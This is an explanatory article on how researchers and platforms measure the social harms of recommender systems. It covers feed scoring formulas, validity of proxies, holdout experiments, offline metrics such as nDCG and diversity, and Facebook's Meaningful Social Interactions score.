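# Choosing what to measure when evaluating the social harms of recommender systems

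## What recommender systems measure, and what makes a measure valid

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks posts, videos, songs or news stories for each user. Social media feeds, streaming services, news apps and online shops use recommenders. Unlike a search engine, a recommender needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as an example of why this matters, because nobody can search for an event they have not yet heard of.

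The same arrangement gives the companies that run these systems a lot of influence over what people read and watch. Critics worry that feeds lower users' well-being, leave them worse informed, weaken their relationships and make political opponents more hostile to one another. Server logs record taps, pauses and return visits, but not these harms. Anyone evaluating whether a feed does harm therefore has to choose something a computer can record, or a question people can answer, and then justify using it as a proxy for the harm.

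### How a feed gets its order

Most large recommenders share a design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, a fast and fairly crude step, then narrows the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to the few hundred or few thousand that might suit the user. A slower model scores each candidate, and the system sorts them by score. Many systems then make one more pass so that no single author or topic fills the feed.

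X (2026), the company formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, with notes that give the scoring formula:

Score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the model's estimate of the probability that this viewer will take action i on this post, such as liking, replying to, sharing or reporting it. The weight wᵢ is a fixed number for that action, positive for a like or a reply and negative for a block, a mute or a report. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, adds up the results for each post, and keeps the posts with the highest totals.

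X's notes give the formula but not the weights, so the weights used here come from outside readers of the code. Social Media Today, a trade publication, relayed Business Insider's reading that copying a post's link has a weight of about 20, which is 40 times that of a like, and that a reply has a weight of about 5. That puts a like at 0.5. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, gives a weight of −43.2 for "not interested" as of August 2026. The probabilities below are invented.

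| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | Not interested (−43.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about an election | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.191 |
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.177 |
| Report on the local water supply | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

For the election post the sum is 0.03 + 0.30 + 0.12 − 0.259, or 0.191, which ranks it first. The viewer is more than three times as likely to like the photo, but likes have little weight. By December, according to Mick, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had fallen to −55.72. If only those two weights change in the table, the photo scores 0.206 and the election post 0.128, so the ranking reverses even though the viewer's tastes are the same.

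Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, rather than the number of likes or reports the post already has. People often misread this, and the weight of −234 for a report in the August code led to the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, explains that the weight has to be large to make any difference because the probability of a report is usually tiny. According to the walk-through, after summing the weighted probabilities, the code cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and takes a quarter off the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

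Choosing which actions go into the sum is also a measurement decision. The formula in the code that Twitter released in 2023 apparently left out "dwell", meaning whether a user pauses over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* counted this as good news, because people pause over trashy material that they would never choose to share. X now lists dwell among its predicted actions, although the August code gave each predicted second of dwell a weight of only 0.004.

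### Six kinds of metric and four levels of objective

Platforms collect a lot of data besides engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day of discussion among 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and sorts the metrics in use into six classes.

| Class | What it records | Examples |
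|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a user chooses to come back | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | A user's action on one item | Click, like, comment, share, time spent watching |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that is the same for every viewer | Toxicity, informativeness, spam |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one post or video | Whether the post was informative |
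| User-level survey | A user's answer about their experience, feelings or attitudes overall | Satisfaction with the platform, life satisfaction |
| User control | A setting that changes what appears later | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

These classes yield very different amounts of data. Everyone who scrolls generates engagement data, while a survey reaches a small fraction of users, and on most platforms at most a few percent of users adjust the ranking controls. But engagement data can be skewed, because a small share of users often accounts for most of it, whereas a platform can send a survey question to a random sample.

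The common complaint that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several things, because Cunningham and colleagues find that metrics serve as objectives at four levels. A company goal is a number for the whole firm or a whole team, such as revenue or daily active users. A team may also have a target for a period of six to twelve months, which it checks by comparing users who got its new features with a holdout group who did not. A launch test is a shorter experiment, typically one or two weeks long, that is used to help decide whether to release a single feature. In the ranking formula, the metric is a prediction about one person and one post. Some metrics fit only some levels. Daily active users can be a company goal but can't be counted for a single post, and a platform can only infer from experiments how much one post adds to the total.

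In the view of Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, the people who run platforms care most about long-run retention and treat engagement as a means to it. Experiments bear out the link. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whose feed had stayed chronological since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Teams still tend to get short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. (Pushed far enough, this habit becomes the McNamara fallacy: deciding by what is easy to measure and treating the rest as unimportant.)

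The levels can also contradict one another. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer quality scores. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, with around 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos that its classifiers rated as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, then recovered, and by three months it had overtaken the comparison group. A two-week launch test would probably have led both companies to choose the option that produced less use in the long run. This is why there is interest in surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that predict a later result.

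All of this concerns what is good for the platform. Retention is a fair measure of whether people come back, but not of whether they benefit, because people also come back to things that are bad for them.

### Harm to a person and harm to a society

Some harms affect individual users, as when a teenager ends the evening feeling worse about herself or a man believes a false health claim. Others affect a whole society, such as hostility between political camps or the loss of agreement on basic facts. Stray and colleagues review both kinds and describe much of the evidence as mixed.

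Harm to a society includes harm to people who never use the platform, so even a large survey of users cannot measure all of it. There is evidence that misinformation lowered vaccination rates during the COVID-19 pandemic and so helped the virus to spread, though when Stray and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly studied whether recommendations played a part. If they did, they also harmed people who did not use the platform but caught the virus from an unvaccinated neighbour.

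Effects on producers also matter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, many publishers say that changes in ranking affect them in ways that experiments on individual users do not detect. If a newspaper sharpens its headlines to suit a feed, all its readers see them, including those who buy the paper at a kiosk.

Averages can also hide harm that is concentrated in a small group. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and a feed full of diet videos is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Polarization can show up in an average because it is a hardening of political divisions across a whole population. Radicalization would hardly move a survey average because it involves a small number of people, who abandon mainstream norms and may turn to violence, but their actions can seriously affect a whole country.

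A person's interests can conflict with society's. A tired user may want light entertainment tonight, while the society they vote in would gain more if they saw an informative news report. No formula settles how much of one to give up for the other. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on evaluating recommenders for everyone they affect, proposes at least asking stakeholders to judge whether a metric's results are meaningful in terms of their own goals. It also acknowledges that metrics for third parties are among the least developed in the field.

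### Constructs, proxies and five kinds of evidence

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary to computer science. A construct is an abstraction that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence, socioeconomic status or loneliness. A proxy is an observable quantity used in its place. A measurement model is the set of assumptions that connects the two. The crudest model sets the two equal, as when a researcher treats income as socioeconomic status.

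Suppose a platform measures loneliness by counting the messages each user exchanges with friends in a week and treating a low count as a sign of loneliness. Once a dashboard shows the result as a weekly "loneliness" figure, people can easily forget that it assumes lonely users message their friends less.

Reliability comes before validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a system that judged teachers by their pupils' test results and gave a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Message counts would fluctuate similarly during exams or holidays. Short records make this worse. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) notes that, for recommender metrics in general, user histories and recommendation lists are often so small that a single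 very popular item can swing the result.

In the simplest model of error, a measurement equals the true value plus an error term:

measured value = true value + error

Taking more measurements corrects for random errors that average out to zero, but not for errors that lean in one direction. For example, men on dating sites overstate their height by more than women do, and collecting more profiles won't remove that bias. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, likewise treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

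A measure is valid to the degree that evidence supports the claim that it measures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, five of which matter most for a case like this one.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers what it is meant to measure. Suppose loneliness is the painful sense of having less closeness than one wants. A message count leaves out the pain, the desire for closeness, and all in-person conversations. It also includes birthday greetings and quarrels, which may not indicate closeness. The form of the relationship between message count and loneliness matters too, since going from no messages to five a week probably means more than going from 200 to 205. Someone could also reject this definition and define loneliness as being alone a lot. Jacobs and Wallach require whoever measures a contested construct to state which understanding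 of it they are using, but they don't require everyone to agree on one.

For *convergent validity*, the platform would compare its message counts with another measure of loneliness that is already trusted to some extent, such as an established questionnaire. If users with few messages also report feeling lonely, that is evidence that the counts measure loneliness. Message counts would also agree with comment counts, but that agreement would not be evidence about loneliness, because both record how busy someone is on the platform.

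A proxy can also measure the wrong construct, and evidence that it does not is called *discriminant validity*. Low message counts might reflect shyness, long working hours, or friends who have moved to a rival app. In a country where most people message elsewhere, the measure would greatly overstate the problem. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American healthcare software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. Costs also reflect access to care. Black patients had had less access, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

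A measure has *predictive validity* if it is related to something outside the measure that should accompany the construct. If lonely people tend to sleep poorly and low message counts indicate loneliness, then users with low counts should sleep worse than others. This is easy to confuse with what machine-learning engineers call "prediction". A model that forecasts next week's message count almost perfectly shows that message counts are predictable, but that is not evidence that they measure loneliness.

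*Consequential validity* concerns what happens once people act on the measure. Of the ideas on the list, it is the one whose status as a kind of validity is most disputed. If the platform rewarded teams for reducing "loneliness", they might add reminders to message old classmates and favour posts that friends will argue over. Interaction counts would rise and measured loneliness would fall, but users may be as lonely as before. Judging teachers by test scores leads to teaching to the test for the same reason. Goodhart's law describes this general tendency of a measure to lose its link to the construct once it becomes a target.

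The two remaining aspects are face validity, whether the numbers look plausible, and hypothesis validity, whether they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that no aspect of validity is pass-or-fail. The message count might be good enough to flag a sudden withdrawal from friends but useless for comparing two countries.

### Holdout groups and standard deviation effects

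Even with a valid measure of loneliness, the platform would not know whether its feed causes loneliness. Suppose it replaces the message count with a questionnaire that scores users from 0 to 100 (loneliest), and wants to know what a new ranking formula does. Comparing this year with last year would mix the formula's effect with those of the season, the news and other changes. So the platform leaves a randomly chosen group of users, called the holdout group, on the old formula. Because chance alone decided who got which formula, a gap between the groups that is too large for chance to explain must come from the formula.

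Say that after three months 10,000 people in each group answer. The holdout group averages 40.0 and the group with the new formula 39.4. A difference of 0.6 points means little until one knows how much people differ anyway, and the usual yardstick for that is the standard deviation (SD). If it is 20 points, and scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within 20 points of the average. The effect in SD units is

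(39.4 − 40.0) / 20 = −0.03 SD

and a researcher can now set it beside a result from a seven-point mood scale or a political thermometer.

Chance alone would make the averages differ a little. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.28 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is roughly 0.05 to 1.15 points, which barely excludes zero. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and the same 0.6-point improvement could not be distinguished from chance.

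Platforms should expect changes to ranking to have small effects on broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization. Cunningham and colleagues report that these effects are typically less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 answers per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of exactly 0.05 SD, and many more if the effect is smaller.

An effect of 0.05 SD would move a person only from the middle of the population to the 52nd percentile. But if loneliness follows a bell curve and everyone became lonelier by that amount, the share of people above the threshold that used to mark the loneliest 5% would rise to about 5.5%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is more than half a million additional people. An average effect doesn't show whether the shift is this even or falls mostly on a few people.

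Holdout groups have a more basic limit when the harm is to a society. Users in the holdout group still read posts by authors who have adapted to the new formula, talk to friends who see the new feed, and vote in the same elections. If a change in ranking makes politics nastier for everyone, the holdout group is affected too, and the measured difference can be close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not treat null results from these experiments as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being or polarization, though such results do not prove a hidden effect either. An experimenter could get closer to an answer by assigning whole towns or friendship networks to one formula or the other, but would then have far fewer units to compare.

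## Scoring recommenders on past clicks: the usual academic test

An experiment with a holdout group needs a platform willing to run it. Academic researchers seldom have one, so most of them test recommenders on records of people's past choices. This method, called offline evaluation because it involves no live users, was designed to measure how well a system predicts clicks and ratings. Some researchers now add scores meant to capture harm.

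### Hiding choices and predicting them

*Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) shows the procedure on a small grid of four users by five items, with ratings in some of the cells. The experimenter hides a few of the known ratings, trains a model on the rest, has it predict the hidden ones, and compares its predictions with the true ratings.

For years the usual comparison was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

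RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (true rating − predicted rating)² )

If a user gave two films 5 and 2 stars and the model predicted 4 and 2, the RMSE is √(1/2), or about 0.7 of a star.

Feeds show ranked lists, not predicted ratings, so newer tests usually hide some of each user's clicks, have the model rank items for that user, and check how high the hidden clicks come. Precision is the share of the list that consists of hidden clicks, and recall is the share of the hidden clicks that made it into the list. Neither depends on the order within the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, does:

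DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best possible list)

Here relᵢ is 1 if the item at rank i is one of the hidden clicks and 0 if it isn't. (With star ratings, researchers can use grades instead of 0 and 1.) A hidden click at the top of the list earns 1 point, one in second place 0.631 and one in third place 0.5. Dividing the list's total by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

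Suppose the hidden part of a 15-year-old's log contains four videos she watched: a dance tutorial, a pasta recipe, a crash diet and a clip that praises skipping meals. Two systems each recommend five videos, and a tick marks the ones she watched.

| Rank | Credit for a hit | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | Dance tutorial ✓ | Crash diet ✓ |
| 2 | 0.631 | Football highlights | Fasting challenge |
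| 3 | 0.500 | Pasta recipe ✓ | Praise for skipping meals ✓ |
| 4 | 0.431 | Guitar lesson | Advert for diet pills |
| 5 | 0.387 | Card trick | "Thin by Friday" |

Both lists have a DCG of 1.5. The best possible list would put all four watched videos at the top and have a DCG of 2.562, so both systems get an nDCG of 0.586. If system B moved its second hit up one place, its nDCG would rise to 0.637 and it would outscore the other system, even though its list is made up entirely of harmful videos.

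The formula has no term for what a video contains. It also counts every hidden click as a sign of what the girl wanted, even though an earlier recommender may have put the diet videos in front of her. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, object that such tests reward a model for finding what users already found, but not for finding something better. Off-policy evaluation adjusts for what the old system showed, but it can't correctly assess a good item that the user never saw, which they consider the core of the problem.

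### Whether the score tracks what people like

Apart from any question of harm, the test is supposed to identify the system whose recommendations people would like most. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) checked whether it does in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They ranked dozens of models by nDCG in the usual way, then ranked them again using much fuller feedback. For MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, this feedback came from 51 users who said how interested they were in watching films pooled from several algorithms' lists. For KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, it came from 1,411 users who had been shown nearly all of 3,327 videos.

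They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. On MovieLens, the target they thought most useful in practice was a list of ten films that people very much wanted to see. The best version of the usual test reached a τ of 0.29 against that target. Ignoring ties, this means it put two models in the right order about 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The model that did best on the fuller feedback ranked 40th on that version of the usual test.

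On KuaiRec, every version of the test had a negative τ, from −0.17 down to −0.59. At −0.5, three out of four pairs of models are in the wrong order. The set-up may explain some of this, since Parajuli and colleagues treated the fraction of a video watched as a rating and the data did not preserve the order of events, but they did not isolate the cause. Those choices are ordinary in the field, and someone who made them without the fuller feedback would have had no warning that the ranking was mostly reversed.

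Even the fuller feedback records only what users were interested in and what they watched, so a test that matched it perfectly would still give system B full credit for recommending the crash diet.

### The charge of the McNamara fallacy

Jannach and Bauer argued that researchers in their own field, recommender systems, compete for gains of a few percent in prediction accuracy because accuracy is easy to compute, and don't know whether the gains matter to anyone. They called this the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who is said to have relied too heavily on easily gathered numbers during the Vietnam War.

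They found 117 relevant papers on recommenders in the 2018 and 2019 proceedings of AAAI and IJCAI, two large general conferences on artificial intelligence. Over 92% relied on offline experiments alone. A handful added a user study, and another small group briefly reported a live experiment. The share relying on offline experiments alone was still almost three in four at RecSys, the field's own conference, which explicitly invites research on users.

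Jannach and Bauer point to several studies, including one from Netflix, in which offline results were a poor guide to how well an algorithm worked in practice. These studies are evidence that the choice of method can change the answer, which a count of methods doesn't prove. They also explain why accurate predictions may not be useful. A shop that perfectly predicts what a customer will buy gains little by recommending it if she would have bought it anyway, and it loses the chance to show her something else. Jannach and Bauer accept that complex models can work, and they cite YouTube's as a success.

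In May 2024, 41 researchers and practitioners discussed evaluation at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Evaluation Perspectives of Recommender Systems*, the report edited by Bauer, Said and Zangerle, describes how researchers often defend a test by citing an earlier paper that used it. That paper may cite another, and so on back to a flawed "original sin" paper. The report lists nDCG among the metrics that can bias an evaluation when researchers use them without justification. It also criticises papers for generally giving one average over all users and leaving out the spread. This omission is serious when evaluating harm, because the damage may fall on only a few users.

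Chance also affects the scores. Joeran Beel, one of the participants, cites a study in which the same algorithm's results on the same data varied by up to 12% depending on which records the random split hid. Many published improvements are smaller than that, at "a few percent". One working group drafted a checklist that would make authors explain their choice of metric, data and split when they submit a paper.

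A year later, Said and colleagues reported that the tools had changed more than the reasoning. Researchers now rank items instead of predicting ratings, and they use nDCG, precision and recall instead of RMSE. Shared software has made experiments easier to repeat, and researchers now discuss fairness. But most work still optimises a score on historical data. Said and colleagues cite a review of papers specifically about evaluation, published from 2017 to 2022, which found that 32% used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. They also report that they have had reviewers object to user studies for not improving an algorithm.

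Bauer helped to organise the Dagstuhl seminar, Jannach joined its group on offline tests, and Said worked on both the seminar report and the 2025 paper, so these critics' three verdicts are not independent. Counts of the methods that studies use are better evidence, and they have hardly changed. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of systems that try to match the mix of a user's interests, found that 88% of studies were offline, 8% included a user study and one ran a live experiment.

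### List diversity as a sign of filter bubbles

Some researchers keep the offline test and add a second score meant to capture a harm. The most common harm to get this treatment is the filter bubble, in which a feed shows people only what fits their existing tastes or beliefs. According to *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), recent studies commonly take a fall in the diversity of recommended items over time as the sign of one. They often measure diversity by entropy:

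s = −Σ f꜀ × log f꜀

where f꜀ is the share of the list that belongs to category c. A list from a single category has an entropy of 0, and a list spread evenly over many categories has a high one. Other studies use coverage, the number of categories in the list divided by the number in the whole catalogue.

Both depend on the choice of categories. Suppose one reader's feed has ten news stories, two each on politics, sport, health, business and science, all from outlets on the reader's political side. When the stories are sorted by topic, the feed's entropy is log 5, or 1.61, the highest possible with five topics. Another reader gets ten stories about politics, half from each side, so the entropy is 0 and, by this measure, the second reader is in the bubble. When the same stories are sorted by political leaning, the first feed's entropy drops to 0 and the second's rises to 0.69, the maximum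 for two sides.

A fall in diversity may also have a cause other than the recommender. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* reports a comparison on MovieLens data in which a difference in user behavior changed diversity more than a change of recommender did.

Showing that a narrow list affects people is harder still. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) sorted 144 studies by what they measured and found inconsistent terminology. They class a filter bubble as something that happens to an individual, and an echo chamber, where a group reinforces its own opinions, as something that happens to a whole system. Other writers use the two terms interchangeably. Polarization, another system-level outcome, has at least twelve definitions in the literature. To infer polarization from a drop in the variety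 of one person's list, a researcher also has to show that the person's beliefs narrowed and that enough people changed in the same way to divide a society.

Diversity studies rarely test whether narrower recommendations change what users believe. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, found only two studies that reported no evidence of a bubble, and both found that recommenders helped users broaden their interests and find common ground with others. Studies that treat falling diversity as the bubble itself can reach this near-consensus without asking any users what they believe. *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025) proposes new diversity metrics to counter filter bubbles but acknowledges that their relevance is still unproven. Field experiments, such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, are needed to test whether changing a feed makes people less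 hostile to their opponents.

### Counting sensitive items

A more direct approach is to label the items and count how many bad ones a system recommends. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, built two datasets for this. One joins MovieLens ratings of 32,604 films to warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where people vote on whether a film contains any of 137 things viewers may want to avoid, from animal deaths to needles. A warning applies if at least 75% of the votes are "yes". The other contains 36 kinds of warning and readers' public "kudos" for 306,111 stories on Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site.

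Their score compares a user's recommendations with the user's own history:

amplification = (share of recommendations with the warning / share of history with the warning) − 1

If 10% of the films in someone's history are gory and 15% of the films recommended to them are, amplification is 50%. Kovacs and colleagues computed amplification for 1,000 random users of each site, using 100 recommendations per user. The personalised systems amplified items with warnings least, and on average recommended a smaller share of sensitive items than users already had in their histories. Amplification was highest for a plain list of the highest-rated films on MovieLens and for random choice on the fan-fiction site.

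That result is reassuring for personalisation, but the evidence is limited. The systems made poor recommendations. On MovieLens, about 2 in 1,000 of the personalised top-ten recommendations were films that the user had rated highly in the hidden data. On the fan-fiction site, the popularity list beat the personalised one on most measures of accuracy. Most films also lack full labels. Nobody had voted on nearly four fifths of the film-warning pairs, so a system that favours obscure films could look safe because few people have checked them.

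The counts also don't establish that anyone was harmed. Of the 1,000 MovieLens users, 57% gave higher average ratings to films with blood and gore than to films without, and 73% of the fan-fiction readers gave more kudos to works with a pornography label. Kovacs and colleagues argue that such material should stay available and that users should be able to avoid it if they choose, so the harm they mean is unwanted exposure. Neither dataset records which topics each user wanted to avoid. With that information, the same calculation would come much closer to measuring that harm.

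Careful labelling doesn't close this gap. The dataset in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) has 3,510 videos from the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai that feature teenagers or are aimed at them, half labelled harmful and half benign. Every pair of labellers scored above 0.90 on Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that people can apply the definition consistently, but it doesn't show what the videos do to a 14-year-old. The researchers chose the even split, so it doesn't show how often teenagers come across harmful ones either.

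### Scoring videos for depth

A feed can also do harm through what it leaves out. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, worry that watching mostly shallow clips weakens attention and well-being. They built a benchmark, SCOPE-Bench, to measure how shallow recommendations are. It rates each video from 0 to 6. A level 0 video mainly evokes a feeling or a laugh, level 3 shows how to do something, level 4 explains a mechanism, and level 6 builds a general principle that a viewer could apply elsewhere.

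Five people from computer science and psychology scored a sample of videos and agreed closely. The team then tested six language models against the human scores and chose Qwen3.7-Max, which gave exactly the same level as the humans 78% of the time. They used it to label about 150,000 videos from each video's caption, category and speech transcript. A list's depth score is the average level of its videos divided by six, here multiplied by 100.

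The team trained 13 recommenders on about a million interactions from 10,000 users and compared their top-20 lists with random picks.

| Full dataset | Recall (%) | Depth (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 0.02 | 6.59 |
| Lowest of the 13 recommenders | 1.64 | 6.70 |
| Highest of the 13 recommenders | 2.65 | 7.59 |

The lowest and highest figures in each column belong to different systems. The recommenders were far better than chance at finding hidden interactions but hardly better than chance at finding depth. One level on the rubric is 16.7 points, so even the deepest lists averaged less than half a level above pure entertainment.

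Deng and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that recommenders consistently favour shallow videos. On the full dataset, all 13 systems recommended slightly deeper videos than chance would, from a catalogue that was mostly shallow. On a smaller sample, eight recommended deeper videos than chance would, one matched chance and four recommended shallower ones. Their measure of engagement is recall, which comes from the same hide-and-predict test and not from anyone's behaviour on a live feed.

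The depth scores are also too low, because a video counts as 0 if it has no usable transcript or if its depth is mainly visual, as in a silent demonstration of how to mend a tap. Deng and colleagues therefore describe the results as a lower bound, and report that handling these videos differently supports the same conclusion.

The larger doubt is whether depth has much to do with harm. The team cites research that links short videos to poorer attention and mental health, but didn't measure either in the people whose clicks it used. Dance, comedy and beauty top the list of low-scoring categories, but a comedy clip isn't harmful just because it explains nothing. The levels are based on how a video explains its subject, not whether it is right, so a false but well-organised account of how vaccines cause disease could reach level 4.

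### The case for testing offline

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), who work in the industry, defend offline testing in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*. They point out that live experiments can take weeks or months to give a clear result, and that some users get a worse system in the meantime. Outsiders can't repeat these experiments because companies own the systems, whereas anyone can rerun an offline test on a public dataset and check it for mistakes. They regard success at predicting behaviour as a loose but useful guide to success online.

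A further advantage when studying harm is that nobody has to see the recommendations being tested. A researcher can find out whether a new formula would send more diet videos to teenagers without sending them any. Warning counts suit this purpose well, provided they are read as counts of exposure.

A repeatable result can still be wrong. Hidasi and Czapp looked at a popular MovieLens dataset that researchers use to test whether a model can learn from the order of a user's choices. About 27% of the ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, and the file lists these ties by film number, so many users seem to have rated films in the same order when they had not. When a model could no longer use order, its recall in the top five fell by 26%, apparently because it could no longer benefit from this false order. Every team that repeats the experiment will get the same misleading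 benefit.

An offline score is more trustworthy when someone has checked it against a live outcome. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports such a check at OTTO, an online shop, where a combination of recall and a newly defined metric strongly predicted units sold. A shop can easily count sales, but checking a harm score this way would require a live measure of harm, which the studies behind the diversity, warning and depth scores did not have.

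In the report by Bauer and colleagues, the Dagstuhl group on long-term effects proposes asking a couple of hundred users directly, for instance about their mood or their feelings towards a political group, and training a model to predict everyone else's answers from their logs. Researchers would have to repeat the survey after any large change to the ranking, because the change may alter which click patterns go with low mood.

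## Measuring connection: Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions score

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open the site. He told the people who ran it to focus on helping users interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. To measure this, the company used a score called Meaningful Social Interactions, or MSI, which rose when people commented on, shared or reacted to one another's posts. Unlike most academics, who test recommenders offline, Facebook could check its measure on a live platform with a holdout group.

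Zuckerberg publicly gave well-being as the reason for the change. Nieman Lab (2018) quoted his complaint that watching video or reading news is too often "just a passive experience". Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed* (2018) quoted an announcement that the feed would instead favour posts that "inspire back-and-forth discussion in the comments".

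The company also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021), by the Wall Street Journal reporters Hagey and Horwitz, describes it using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked that year. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, and more comments would ease that fear even if they didn't bring people closer together.

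### Active and passive use

Two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), had set out the scientific case in *Hard Questions* a month before the change. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts. In one experiment, University of Michigan students were randomly assigned to spend ten minutes either reading Facebook or using it to post or talk to friends. By the end of the day, the readers were in a worse mood than the others. The experiment appears to be the first of two studies in *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being*. The second questioned people during their daily lives and attributed the drop in mood to envy.

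Ginsberg and Burke also cited a study by Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. People reported feeling less lonely, less depressed and better supported when they sent or received more messages, comments or Timeline posts. The benefits were stronger when they talked with close friends, and broadcasting status updates alone did not bring them. A third study, from UC San Diego and Yale, found that people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

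The two-way split had already lost some of this detail. According to *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life*, Burke and her colleagues originally separated four things: receiving messages and likes, sending them, broadcasting to everyone, and looking at other people's content. Later researchers dropped receiving and merged sending with broadcasting as "active use", which put a private message to a sister in the same category as a status update to 500 acquaintances.

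Most later reviews found little support for the split. Valkenburg, van Driel and Beyens (2022), in *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being*, examined 40 survey studies published between 2017 and 2021. Thirty-six of them defined active or passive use in a way no other study did, and most did not support the claim that active use goes with feeling better and passive use with feeling worse. Correlations between active use and life satisfaction ranged from −0.08 to +0.26. Of three earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, one supported the claim about active use and two contradicted it.

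A larger meta-analysis, *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, pooled 897 results from 141 studies of about 145,000 people. Most of the correlations were between −0.10 and 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 means that one quantity accounts for 1% of the variation in the other. Godard, whose thesis includes this analysis, writes that the value of the active–passive framework "remains unclear".

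Weak average correlations could hide benefits for some people and harm to others, so they do not prove that talking to friends online is useless. *Do Social Networking Sites Influence Well-Being* (2022) accordingly divides active and passive use into narrower types and takes the user's characteristics into account. In this revised model, active use is not always beneficial and passive use is not always harmful. The model is more plausible but much harder to turn into a score, because the value of a comment depends on what it says, who wrote it and who reads it.

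### How Facebook set the points

Facebook put together the first version of MSI in just over a month at the end of 2017, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN Business report on the leaked documents.

For their main evidence, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and analysed experiments that had given some posts slightly more likes or comments. They used the experimental results to predict how many more original posts people would write. Because this prediction was about how much people posted, not whether they found the feedback meaningful, a comment could earn a high weight for encouraging the author to post again, even if it did nothing for the friendship.

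Metz gives these points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A photo or video was enough to make a share or message significant. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points except for events, where they list 5 for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

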